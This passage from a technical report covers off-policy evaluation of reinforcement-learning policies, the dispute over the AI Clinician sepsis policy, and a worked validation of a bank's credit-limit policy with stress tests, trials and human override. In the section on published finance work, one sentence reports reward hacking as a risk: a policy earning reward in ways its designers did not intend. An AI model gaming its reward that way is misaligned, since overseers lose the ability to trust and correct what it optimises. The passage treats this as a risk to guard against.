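They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to existing practice. If the old and new credit policies agreed on 95 per cent of accounts each month, they would agree for the whole year on about 5,400 of the 10,000 accounts.

Overlap means that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take in the same situation. Many banks set limits by fixed rules, so there is no overlap wherever the new policy would act differently. If the old rule never raised a limit after a missed payment, the bank can't use its records to estimate what such a raise would earn, however many accounts they cover. Where the new policy would make such a raise, plain importance sampling in effect counts the account's return as zero, while the weighted form leaves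 the account out and estimates the policy's value from the rest. The weights don't reveal this problem, because the data contain no such raises that could receive large weights.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation learns the new policy's action values from single steps, so it doesn't need whole matching histories. It starts with an estimate Q̂ of zero everywhere and calculates a target for each recorded step:

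y = r + γQ̂(s′, π_new(s′))

A regression or neural network then learns to predict these targets from the recorded state and action, and the cycle repeats with the new Q̂. The reward and next state come from the records, but the next action is the one the new policy would choose. For an account that earns 12 every month after a raise, the successive estimates are 12, 22.8, 32.5 and so on, approaching 120.

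This method uses every recorded month, including months from accounts that were later treated differently. But the network must be flexible enough to fit the true values, the state must contain whatever affects the next month, and the records must include actions like those the new policy would take. If the bank never raised a limit above $6,000, the network must extrapolate the value of a raise to $8,000 from raises to lower limits, and any error carries back into the targets for earlier months.

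Gottesman and colleagues found that a fitted model can be far wrong. They used a related method that models how patients move from one state to the next, and its estimate for the learned policy was so high that it implied no deaths in a group of patients where 21 per cent had died.

### The doubly robust combination

A doubly robust estimator starts with the fitted values and uses importance sampling only to correct their errors. It works backwards from the last step:

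V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ[rₜ + γV_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action, and V̂ averages Q̂ over the new policy's actions. The bracketed term is the difference between what followed the action and what the model predicted.

Consider a single decision where the new policy always raises, raising is truly worth 120, and the old policy raised half the time. These are the average estimates when the fitted value, the assumed probability or both are wrong:

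| Fitted value of raising | Assumed chance that the old policy raised | Importance sampling | Fitted value alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 110 (wrong) | 50% | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| 120 | 80% (wrong) | 75 | 120 | 120 |
| 110 (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 75 | 110 | 116 |

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either part is right. It still multiplies ratios over many steps, so it can vary widely when few records match. In the sepsis data, the unweighted version gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted version was steadier and gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, but it also picked up some of the fitted model's upward bias. When Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without a model, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

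### Reasons that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A factor missing from them is an unmeasured confounder. Suppose credit officers phoned 1,000 customers whose records look identical. Half sounded secure in their jobs and half did not, but nobody wrote this down:

| Customers | Number | Raised | Value of raising | Value of holding |
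|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounded secure | 500 | 400 | 140 | 100 |
| Sounded insecure | 500 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The 500 raised accounts returned an average of 124. Since the bank raised half the limits, importance sampling estimates that raising all of them would earn 124 per account. Fitted Q evaluation gives the same estimate, and the doubly robust method leaves it unchanged because its correction is zero. Raising every limit would in fact earn 100, and data from more accounts would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. The old decisions earned 112, so the new policy appears to earn 12 more per account but would actually earn 12 less.

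In medicine, the missing factor is often a doctor's impression of the patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as rarely true. A bank whose old policy was a computer program is in a better position because it can log every input and probability the program used. It loses this advantage where officers overrode the program or customers asked for raises for their own reasons.

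### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The only reward is 100 if the patient survives or −100 if the patient dies.

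They built 500 candidate policies, picked the one with the highest lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling, and tested it on data from a second set of hospitals. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On this reward scale, 84.5 implies that roughly 8 per cent of patients or fewer would die, whereas 16.4 per cent of patients in the second set died in hospital. According to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an estimate that the policy would halve those deaths needed unusually strong evidence.

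The paper's other main evidence was that patients whose doses matched the policy's advice had the lowest mortality. Five months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), had shown that this pattern is weak evidence for a policy. In their data, mortality was also lowest when doctors' doses were closest to those of a policy that gives no drugs, or of one that picks doses at random. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to save lives.

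Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 runs, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors, which should have raised doubts. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI Clinician would have treated differently, so it barely tests the policy on the hardest cases. They also objected to the four-hour intervals. A patient's blood pressure could collapse and recover under treatment within one interval, and the record would then show a patient with normal pressure being given a vasopressor.

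They then trained their own version on 5,366 patients, using one-hour intervals. For one patient, it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their work was a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients. They also objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues' replication had studied a different model and only patients who received both treatments, and that a single patient's chart could not show how the AI Clinician behaves.

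Their answer on the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They explained that its estimate includes only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. But their explanation means that the estimator can rank a terrible policy above the doctors' because of which patients remain in the sample. The AI Clinician's higher drug use shows only that its estimate is based on different patients.

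They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. That can still leave little evidence for judging a series of decisions. If doctors choose the recommended action 5 per cent of the time at each of two steps, only 1 patient in 400 matches at both. Finally, when their model of patients simulated the doctors' treatment, it gave a death rate of 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5 per cent. This is a good check of the model where data are plentiful, but the dispute is about treatments that doctors seldom gave.

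### Which patients drive the estimate

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) used prototypes to find out which patients the AI Clinician's estimated value depends on. Importance sampling requires the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, which hospitals don't record. Matsson and Johansson estimated it by comparing each patient's history with ten prototypes, which are parts of real patients' histories.

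An encoder turns each patient history into a vector. The model computes the vector's similarity to each prototype as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them, and keeps the two most similar prototypes. For each treatment, it multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds the results, then converts the totals into probabilities. A clinician can then compare what doctors usually did for each prototype patient with what the new policy recommends.

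Suppose the bank's old policy raised limits for 60 per cent of customers like Ana, 5 per cent of those like Ben and none of those like Carla, while the new policy would raise them for everyone. If the old policy raised a customer's limit, that decision gets a weight of 1.7 for a customer like Ana and 20 for one like Ben. The records contain no evidence about raising limits for customers like Carla, and the bank can identify exactly which kind of customer is missing.

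Matsson and Johansson recreated the AI Clinician and again found that it and the no-drug policy both appeared to beat the doctors. Four of the prototypes help to explain why:

| Prototype patient | What doctors did | Problem for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Treated aggressively | The no-drug policy's estimate leaves out most such patients, who are probably at high risk of dying |
| 7 | Usually gave nothing to this relatively healthy kind of patient | The AI Clinician recommends fluids, so the few who received them get large weights |
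| 6 and 9 | Never gave the recommended mix of moderate fluids and low vasopressors | There is no overlap, so the estimate does not reflect this choice |

Prototype 7 is directly relevant to the earlier dispute because it shows that a policy can recommend more treatment than doctors give even when much of its evidence comes from healthier patients.

The method also divides the total value among the prototypes in proportion to each patient's similarity to them. At the first step, the AI Clinician appeared better than the doctors for patients like prototype 9. Eight hours later, it appeared worse for those patients and slightly better for patients like prototype 6, for whom it recommends the combination that doctors never gave.

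Using prototypes makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. The model predicted doctors' actions correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for an ordinary recurrent network. In a sepsis simulator where the policy's true value is known and the reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, a simpler prototype model's estimates were off by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary network. Even 0.40 corresponds to an error of 20 percentage points in mortality, so importance sampling caused far more of the error than the use of prototypes did. As with PW-Net, the similarities come from an encoder that nobody can interpret.

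### Finding the records that move the result

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for individual records instead of types of patient. A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the estimate when it is missing:

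Iⱼ = V̂₋ⱼ − V̂

One method for checking an estimate of a policy's value measures how much the estimate changes when a single transition is removed from the data. It divides the size of this change by the size of the estimate and flags any transition for which the result is above 5 per cent. Refitting the model without each transition in turn would take too long, so the method uses exact formulas, derived for two kinds of fitted Q evaluation and several kinds of importance sampling. In the experiments, the value of an action is the average over similar recorded cases.

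If no transition is influential, the estimate passes this check. If some are, an expert judges whether they are typical. The method rejects the estimate without consulting an expert if an influential transition leads to a dead end, a state where the data contain no example of the action the new policy would take next.

They tested this on simulated cancer patients, with a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops:

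| Data | Error in the estimate | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of records | Under 1% | Nothing |
| Too few records | 38% | A sequence ending in a dead end |
| Somewhat random responses to treatment | 8% | Several typical patients |
| Some extreme outliers | 23% | Patients who responded abnormally |

No clinician took part in this test. The researchers assumed that one would accept the typical patients and reject the abnormal ones.

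An intensive-care specialist did take part in the next test, which used real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions in the evaluation data, which came from 346 patient histories. One had an influence of 29 per cent. It showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure, but the patient was alert and had normal readings before and after, so the specialist judged it a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another flagged transition, the recorded time of a treatment appeared to be wrong. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither transition was influential.

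Reviewing six records is a sensible use of an expert's time, since nobody could check all 6,863. A bank could have an expert check flagged records for errors such as a payment posted twice or a default recorded in the wrong month. However, the method flags only records whose individual removal noticeably changes the estimate. If a software fault misdated payments on 500 accounts, removing any one of them would hardly change the estimate. The method can also miss errors caused by unrecorded reasons. In the phone-call example, removing a single raised account changes the estimate of 124 by about 0.1 per cent at most, so the method would flag nothing although the estimate is 24 too high.

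A data point's influence on the estimate also depends on the estimator. In one set of simulated patients, the five most influential patients were different for each of three forms of importance sampling. A bank that switches estimators would therefore need a new review.

### Later sepsis policies

Later work on the AI Clinician has focused more on safety and use in hospitals. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed it against four clinical hazards they had defined. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, used it to examine whether emergency-department data are adequate for such models.

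According to *AI Clinician XP2*, a February 2023 trial registration from Imperial College London, researchers first showed the AI Clinician's advice to off-duty doctors and then planned to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units. The bedside study would test whether this was feasible, and a later randomised trial would measure the effect on patients. The registration lists the study's status as unknown.

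Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) checked a newer policy more thoroughly in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained it to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving a first. They developed it with 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling estimated its reward at 31 points above the doctors', with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15 to 52. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors had acted as the policy recommended.

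The policy would start vasopressin in far more patients than doctors did (87 per cent versus 31 per cent). Kalimouttou and colleagues planned several tests for confounding. In one, they repeated the analysis with an outcome that treatment shouldn't affect, which was whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered time block. An apparent effect on that outcome would have suggested bias.

They also calculated E-values, which measure how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. *ABC’S of AI*, a commentary on the study, gives 1.46 as an example, which is about what the standard formula produces for these odds. An unrecorded factor linked to both the treatment and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole association. That link is modest compared with the one in the phone-call example, where customers who sounded secure were four times as likely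 to get a raise.

### What a confidence interval covers

An interval around an estimate helps a bank judge how much of the result might be due to chance. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that interval estimates have received less attention than single-number estimates, and describes several ways to calculate intervals. One uses concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average is likely to be from its true value.

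These limits can be too loose to use. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts returns between 0 and 200 over the year and a matching account has a weight of 4,096. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple limit of this kind, gives a lower 95 per cent bound about 10,000 below the estimate. More refined inequalities give tighter bounds, but Gottesman and colleagues found in 2020 that such bounds are often too conservative in practice.

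When few records match, the bootstrap has the opposite fault and can give an interval that is too narrow. It repeatedly draws accounts at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time and reports the range that contains most of the results. If the only two matching accounts earned 84 and 88, every weighted estimate lies between those figures. If 4 per cent of customers default in a year, there is a 92 per cent chance that neither account defaulted, in which case the interval does not reflect the risk of default. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their bootstrap interval might be biased because weighted importance sampling is biased.

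Recent methods aim to make better use of limited data. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals that combine real and synthetic data, which might suit a bank that already has a simulator of its customers. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the bootstrap on a fitted model of the environment, for problems small enough to list every state in a table. To use this method, the bank would first have to sort its five continuous inputs into bands.

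*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluating a policy takes less data than finding the best one, because the data need to cover only the situations and actions that this policy would lead to. It suggests that a narrow interval for the new policy's value, centred above the old policy's value, indicates that the new policy is safe to deploy, while a wide interval means the data don't support a confident claim.

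The advice about wide intervals is sound, but a narrow interval is reassuring only if the records contain the reasons for past decisions. In the phone-call example, the 500 accounts whose limits were raised give a 95 per cent interval of about 121 to 127. This is above the old policy's 112, yet the true value of raising every limit is 100. The bank could remove this bias by choosing at random which customers' limits to raise, so that an officer's impression no longer affects the choice.

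## What a full validation would require, and how far explanations meet it

Choosing some raises at random would give the invented bank a better estimate of what its policy earns, but before using the policy, the bank also has to show what the policy is for, what the reward leaves out, how the policy performs in a recession and who can stop it. Banks keep such evidence in a validation file. In the invented file below, a network decides using account figures and two predicted concepts, job loss and recent borrowing elsewhere. The bank also keeps several prototype customers for each action, which credit officers can use for comparison. Figures without a named source are invented.

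### Purpose and reward

The Federal Reserve notes in SR 26-2 that good development usually begins with a clear statement of purpose. The invented bank states that its policy will change the limits of existing personal card customers each month to increase long-run profit without leading customers into debt they can't repay. The reward covers only the profit goal. It includes income and default losses, so a customer who struggles for years but keeps paying interest counts as a success.

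Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *More Credit, More Debt*, used data on more than 70 per cent of the American card market to see whose credit limits rise. About 12 per cent of cards get a raise each year, and banks initiate about four fifths of these raises. Each quarter, banks raise the limits of almost 4 per cent of customers who carry debt from month to month, compared with 2 per cent of those who pay in full. Within about six months of a raise, debt grows by about 30 per cent of the added credit. Bord and colleagues couldn't see the banks' algorithms, but a system that maximises profit would probably produce this pattern, because customers who carry debt are the most profitable. The policy that Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained on revenue less provisions also favoured customers who pay higher interest rates.

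Britain prohibits credit-limit increases for customers in persistent debt, and Canada requires the customer's consent to any increase. In Bord and colleagues' economic model, a ban like Britain's helps customers with poor self-control more than it hurts other customers. King's College London's summary of the research, *New research finds banks' algorithms are driving Americans deeper into debt*, reports an overall gain in consumer welfare of about 1 per cent from such safeguards. These results depend on the model's assumptions about self-control, so they don't determine what the bank's reward should be, but they are good reason for a validator to challenge a reward that ignores customers' welfare.

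One way to do so is to work out how large the omitted cost must be to change a decision. Raising the limit on the original account earns 12 a month and holding it earns 10, so any cost to the customer above 2 a month would make holding better. The file should report this calculation for the whole portfolio. If a charge of 1 a month would reverse 3 per cent of raises, the omission matters little, but if it would reverse 40 per cent, senior managers rather than engineers should choose the reward.

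Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, show how much the definition can matter. They simulated debt collection on a million loans and compared policies such as texting borrowers and visiting them. One measure scored each recovered loan as its balance minus the discount first offered, even if the borrower paid under a later offer. The other counted the cash received. Visiting borrowers ranked last on the first measure but first on cash received. Neither measure subtracted the cost of the visits, and including that cost might change the ranking again.

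Technical adjustments to the reward need the same scrutiny. Bousoulas and Grassitelli trained one of their policies on tanh(profit/2,000), which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A loss of €4,000 gives a reward of −0.964 and a loss of €10,000 gives −0.9999, so the policy is penalized only slightly more for the larger loss. The adjusted reward followed profit almost perfectly in their training runs, but a recession could produce losses large enough for the difference to matter.

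### Data and simulator

Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe the usual data checks for missing entries, impossible values and inconsistent formats. Validating a policy also requires a record of which actions the data contain and when the bank took them. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues had data on 3,290 limit increases from the second half of 2021, most of them by the same proportion. Such data can't show how customers respond to larger increases or behave in a recession.

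The simulator needs its own validation. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) observes that institutions validate a trading strategy but not the simulator that produces its results. Simulator errors do more damage with a credit-limit policy than in backtesting, because the policy learns from the simulator as well as being tested on it.

In Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues' simulator, errors in predicted balances added up to 54 per cent of the balances, compared with 136 per cent for predicting the average for everyone. The simulator had therefore learned a good deal, but the policy depends on how much raising a customer's limit changes the balance, which is harder to predict. When they applied SHAP to the part of the simulator that predicts the type of balance, the customer's new limit mattered less than the old one. A simulator can predict most balances well from past balances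 and still be wrong about the effect of raising a limit.

The bank should test that effect separately. If its simulator predicts that a $400 raise adds $40 of debt, but customers who got raises at random borrowed $120 more, the simulator fails this test even if it predicts overall balances well.

Bousoulas and Grassitelli's simulator has a more basic limitation, which is that customers' default probabilities don't depend on the credit limits the policy sets. A higher limit only reduces the share of debt the bank recovers after a default, from about 65 per cent at a limit of €1,000 to 54 per cent at €10,000. Tests in this simulator therefore can't show whether the policy would push customers into default by letting them borrow more.

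### The explanation's own results

The file lists each claim the bank makes about its policy, together with the result of testing it:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The factors in a refusal letter caused the refusal | Move those factors close to the approval line | Reverses 94% of ordinary refusals, but only 71% where the policy predicts a job loss |
| An account is close to a prototype because they share the features that officers see | Change one shared feature at a time | Changing credit use increases the distance, but changing missed payments doesn't |
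| The job-loss score reflects only job loss | Compare customers who have all lost their jobs but differ in credit use | The average score is 0.95 for heavy users of credit and 0.85 for light users |

None of the claims passes as written. The bank can keep the first claim for ordinary refusals and have credit officers decide the job-loss cases, so that the letters give the officers' own reasons. It should tell officers that the prototypes give no information about missed payments. It could round the job-loss score to 0 or 1 before the network uses it, then retrain and test again. A file that records these failures is more useful than one that records only that the bank used an explainable model.

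### Comparison with simpler policies

The bank then compares its network with a tree of 24 leaves and a one-line rule, which raises a limit by 10 per cent if the customer uses 30 to 80 per cent of it and has missed no payments this year:

| Policy | Estimated value per account | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 100 | – |
| One-line rule | 104 | 101 to 107 |
| Tree | 107 | 102 to 112 |
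| Network | 109 | 101 to 117 |

The network's lead over the tree is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, and the intervals may also be too narrow. In debt collection, Prado and colleagues found that several simple estimators agreed closely but underestimated the score of the home-visit policy by about a fifth, because hidden factors had influenced which borrowers got more contact. Estimates from randomised decisions avoided this error, but their intervals were about three times as wide. If the network's interval widened that much, it would run from 85 to 133, and the bank couldn't be sure that the network beats its existing policy.

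Simple benchmarks can be hard to beat in finance. Much of the evidence comes from hedging, in which a bank that has sold an option (a right to buy or sell a share at a set price) trades the share to offset its risk. The Black–Scholes formula gives a standard amount to hold, called delta. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, describe Ruf and Wang's test of a fixed rule that held 0.9 times delta for options to buy and 1.1 times delta for options to sell. The rule beat 14 of 16 models, including all the neural networks, with daily trading, and every model with trading every two days. The test ignored trading costs and covered only one period at a time, which may favour simple rules.

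Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues' policy beat seven alternatives in their simulator, including raising credit limits for everyone without arrears. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests another kind of benchmark for medicine. Its method trains a readable model of existing decisions and derives new policies from that model, which makes the new policies easier to evaluate from past data. The bank could likewise fit a decision tree to its existing policy and change the decisions at a few of the tree's leaves.

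Based on these figures, the bank could reasonably choose the tree and stop. But suppose it keeps both candidates for now, because a lead of 2 per account would matter across 200,000 accounts.

### Stress tests

In the recession test, default losses double for a year. During that year, the original account earns 4 a month if the bank raises its limit and 7 if it doesn't. Raising now is worth about 63, while holding for the year and raising afterwards is worth about 84, so the bank should wait. But the policy may not detect the recession in time. None of the five inputs in the Advanzia policies measures the state of the economy, so such a policy can respond only once default probabilities or credit use change. The file should report how many months the policy keeps raising limits before it stops.

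Bousoulas and Grassitelli leave testing under a downturn to future work. Their design would make such tests fairly easy, because the default model is separate from the policy. A bank could substitute default rates from a past recession without retraining anything.

To test corrupted inputs, the testers set the missed-payments field to zero for every customer. A check for impossible values would miss this error, because zero is a valid entry. The bank would detect it by also comparing the whole column with last month's, because the share of customers with a missed payment would fall from 20 per cent to zero overnight. The system should leave every limit unchanged until someone repairs the data.

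Simulator error can matter as much as the recession itself. Suppose the policy adds $80 million of credit just before 12 per cent of customers default, and the bank recovers 40 per cent of what they owe. The extra loss is $1.7 million if defaulting customers have used 30 per cent of their added credit, as the average customer does, and $5.8 million if they have used all of it. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues include a factor for how much of their limit customers use before default, and found that it strongly affected what their policy learned. The bank should run its frozen policy under a range of such assumptions and report which ones stop it from beating the tree.

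### A silent run and a limited trial

For three months, the new policies make decisions that nobody carries out, while the existing policy sets the limits. This silent run tests the data feeds, and officers can examine accounts for which the policies choose different limits. It can't show how much the new decisions would earn. It also doesn't test the new policies on accounts that have developed under their own limits, because the old limits stay in force.

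A trial on 2,000 randomly chosen accounts comes next. With raises capped at 10 per cent and an average limit of $4,000, one round can add at most $800,000 of credit. That is a sensible first step for safety, but it is too small to compare the network with the tree. A common rule of thumb for the number of accounts needed in each group is:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of returns between accounts, and δ is the difference the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting. If σ is 60 and δ is 2, each group needs 14,400 accounts. With 1,000 accounts in each group, the bank could reliably detect only differences of about 7.6 or more.

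If the first stage causes no harm, the bank can randomly assign 14,400 accounts each to the existing policy, the tree and the network. The trial should last at least 24 months, because a one-year trial would miss the jump in losses in the earlier example. The bank should also decide in advance what would end the trial early, such as arrears 20 per cent above those in the existing policy's group.

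### Hard limits and human override

A monthly cap of 10 per cent still allows a limit to more than triple in a year. Twelve raises in a row would multiply it by 1.1¹², or about 3.1, and turn $4,000 into more than $12,500. The bank therefore also needs an annual cap, such as 20 per cent. Limits did grow rapidly in Bousoulas and Grassitelli's simulations, where the average rose from about €300 to more than €8,000 in two years under policies that could raise a limit by up to 40 per cent at a time.

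The other limits block credit line increases after two missed payments and cap the total credit added across the portfolio each month. One limit is a legal duty, because American card issuers must consider a customer's ability to pay before raising a credit line, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Credit Line Management* notes. A policy trained on profit may violate that duty unless the bank builds it in.

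Trading researchers recommend similar controls. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) advises desks to cut the policy's actions back to their risk limits, stop trading when markets become hard to trade in, and record its inputs and chosen actions. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) combines a learned hedging policy with a readable safety layer.

Officers should be able to overrule any decision, and one named manager should be able to switch the whole portfolio back to the existing policy. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues similarly leave the final judgement to a human analyst. Officers must record their reasons, or the next evaluation will have the same hidden factors as the phone-call example. They also need time to review cases. If the system refers 2 per cent of 200,000 accounts each month and each review takes five minutes, the work will occupy about two full-time employees.

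### Monitoring after launch

The bank then tracks four measures:

| Measure | Normal level | Investigate if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of actions | 5% of limits raised | Below 3% or above 8% in a month | The same number of raises going to different customers |
| Distance to the nearest prototype | 1% of accounts beyond the threshold | Above 3% | Changes in anything the encoder ignores |
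| Concept accuracy | 90% on a checked sample | Below 85% | Extra information in a correct score |
| Predicted against realised returns | Within 3% | More than 5% apart in any group | Losses that arrive later |

Concept accuracy can mislead if the concept is rare. If 2 per cent of customers have lost their jobs, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them, and a model that never predicted job loss would be 98 per cent accurate. The bank should check 150 customers with high scores and 150 with low ones, then report the results for each group separately.

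The first two measures are available every month, but the returns take a year or two. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* also recommends watching how far a policy drifts from benchmark hedges. The bank's equivalent is how often the network and the tree disagree. A rise in disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but officers can look at the accounts involved long before the returns arrive.

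### Learning from customers the policy has changed

Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues propose rebuilding their simulator every six months from customers' latest behaviour. By then, the policy has influenced that behaviour. Suppose a customer owes $1,200 on a $4,000 limit, so credit use is 30 per cent. Each time the bank raises the limit by 10 per cent, the customer borrows more until credit use returns to 30 per cent, in line with the American evidence. After ten raises, the limit is about $10,400 and the debt about $3,100, but credit use is still 30 per cent. A policy based mainly on credit use would treat the account as unchanged and raise the limit again. The bank should therefore monitor debt in dollars and as a share of income.

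The policy also determines what data the bank collects. If it stops raising limits for people with irregular incomes, the bank gets no new evidence about how they would handle a raise, and a mistaken refusal could continue through every retraining. To avoid this, the bank could choose at random between raising and holding for 1 per cent of accounts, but only where both actions satisfy the hard limits. It should also keep a few thousand accounts on the old policy. If arrears rise equally under the old and new policies, the economy is a more likely cause than the new policy.

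### When retraining produces a new model

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that model-risk practice largely assumes that a validated model gives stable outputs between reviews. That assumption holds for a frozen policy but not for a retrained one. Cohen and colleagues note that a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and other randomness in training.

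One of Bousoulas and Grassitelli's policies made an average profit of about 600 a month on the customers it trained on, and over 1,000 with some random seeds. On one group of new customers it made about 150, give or take 130. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained their policy with ten different seeds, but their description of whom it favours comes from a single run. Another run might have earned as much by favouring different people.

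Average profit can hide such differences. If two versions of the invented network earn the same but disagree on 8 per cent of accounts, 16,000 customers get a different decision because of a random seed. The bank should therefore validate both the training procedure and the particular version it launches. It should run each new version on the same 10,000 reference accounts and repeat all the explanation tests. If more than 1 per cent of decisions changed, or any test failed, the bank would carry out a full validation.

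The bank must also evaluate the version it chooses on data it didn't use to choose it. If ten versions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4, the highest estimate will be about 6 too high on average, which is three times the network's apparent lead over the tree.

### What finance has published

No published study appears to have validated an explanation of a reinforcement-learning policy against SR 26-2 or its predecessor, SR 11-7, though existing work covers parts of the task.

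Cohen and colleagues come closest to a general list of the risks. They argue that machine learning lets a firm trade some risks for others. A traditional hedging model is easy to check but may miss much of how the market behaves, while a network can capture more but reacts less predictably to errors in its data. Reinforcement learning adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and training on simulated data adds hidden model risk. Their paper reviews risks and remedies but doesn't test whether any explanation is true.

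Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, use the word "prototype" for a personality trait, not a past case. They trained five investment agents, each for a different trait, such as conscientiousness. Each agent divides 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month among savings, property, shares, luxury goods and mortgage payments. Training rewards portfolio growth but penalises an agent for departing from a fixed mix chosen for its trait. For conscientiousness, the mix is 65 per cent mortgage payments, 28 per cent property and 7 per cent savings. The advice to a customer blends the five agents' allocations, weighted by the customer's personality scores.

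The fixed mixes make each agent's general tendency easy to describe, but they don't explain the timing of its actions. The conscientious agent bought property first and paid off the mortgage later, although its mix never changes. Maree and Omlin don't know whether the agents' growing caution comes from the reward or from the penalty. They also didn't test the advice on customers. In their simulation, based on 30 years of index data, one blended policy ended with 20.3 million kroner, while buying only shares produced 27.7 million. The case for accepting 7.4 million less depends on the assumption that people are happier when their investments match their personality.

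Several papers explain hedging policies. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) applied SHAP to one and found that, without trading costs, delta was the most important input, which is reassuring because delta is close to the textbook answer. *Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025) applied SHAP to policies that hedge options on interest-rate swaps, and linked a wider spread of SHAP values to heavier trading. Both findings make sense, but a sensible ranking of inputs can't show that a hedge is the right size.

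*X Hedging* (Aaslund, Berge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural networks with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. In simulations, LightGBM hedged about as well as the networks, and it still worked well with a tenth of the training data. The paper argues that LightGBM also gives better explanations, partly because an earlier user study found that people understood such combinations of trees almost as well as single trees. The learned strategy is smoothed before it is plotted, so the plots show a neater rule than the one used to trade.

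For trading, the linear policy by Dispoto and colleagues remains the most readable example. Research on credit limits offers less explanation. Bousoulas and Grassitelli provide no method for explaining individual decisions, while Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues apply SHAP to their simulator and describe the policy with charts of the customers it selects. In *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning*, Pestana and Areyan (2025) automated a Venezuelan bank's limit increases without reinforcement learning and reported almost perfect agreement with the bank's committee, which means such a model would also reproduce the committee's mistakes.

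### How each method meets the requirements

The verdicts in this table assume that each method has passed the relevant tests:

| Method | Conceptual soundness | Outcomes analysis | Ongoing monitoring | Effective challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partial: shows which inputs matter, but not whether they should | Weak: can help to locate a forecast error, but makes no forecast | Partial: a change in the main inputs can reveal a change in behaviour | Partial: reviewers can test a claim by editing an account |
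| Value decomposition | Partial: shows what the reward pays for, but not what it omits | Strong: gives separate forecasts of income and losses to compare with results | Strong, but slow: shows which forecast has gone wrong | Partial: risk staff can dispute the figures, but not see which inputs produced them |
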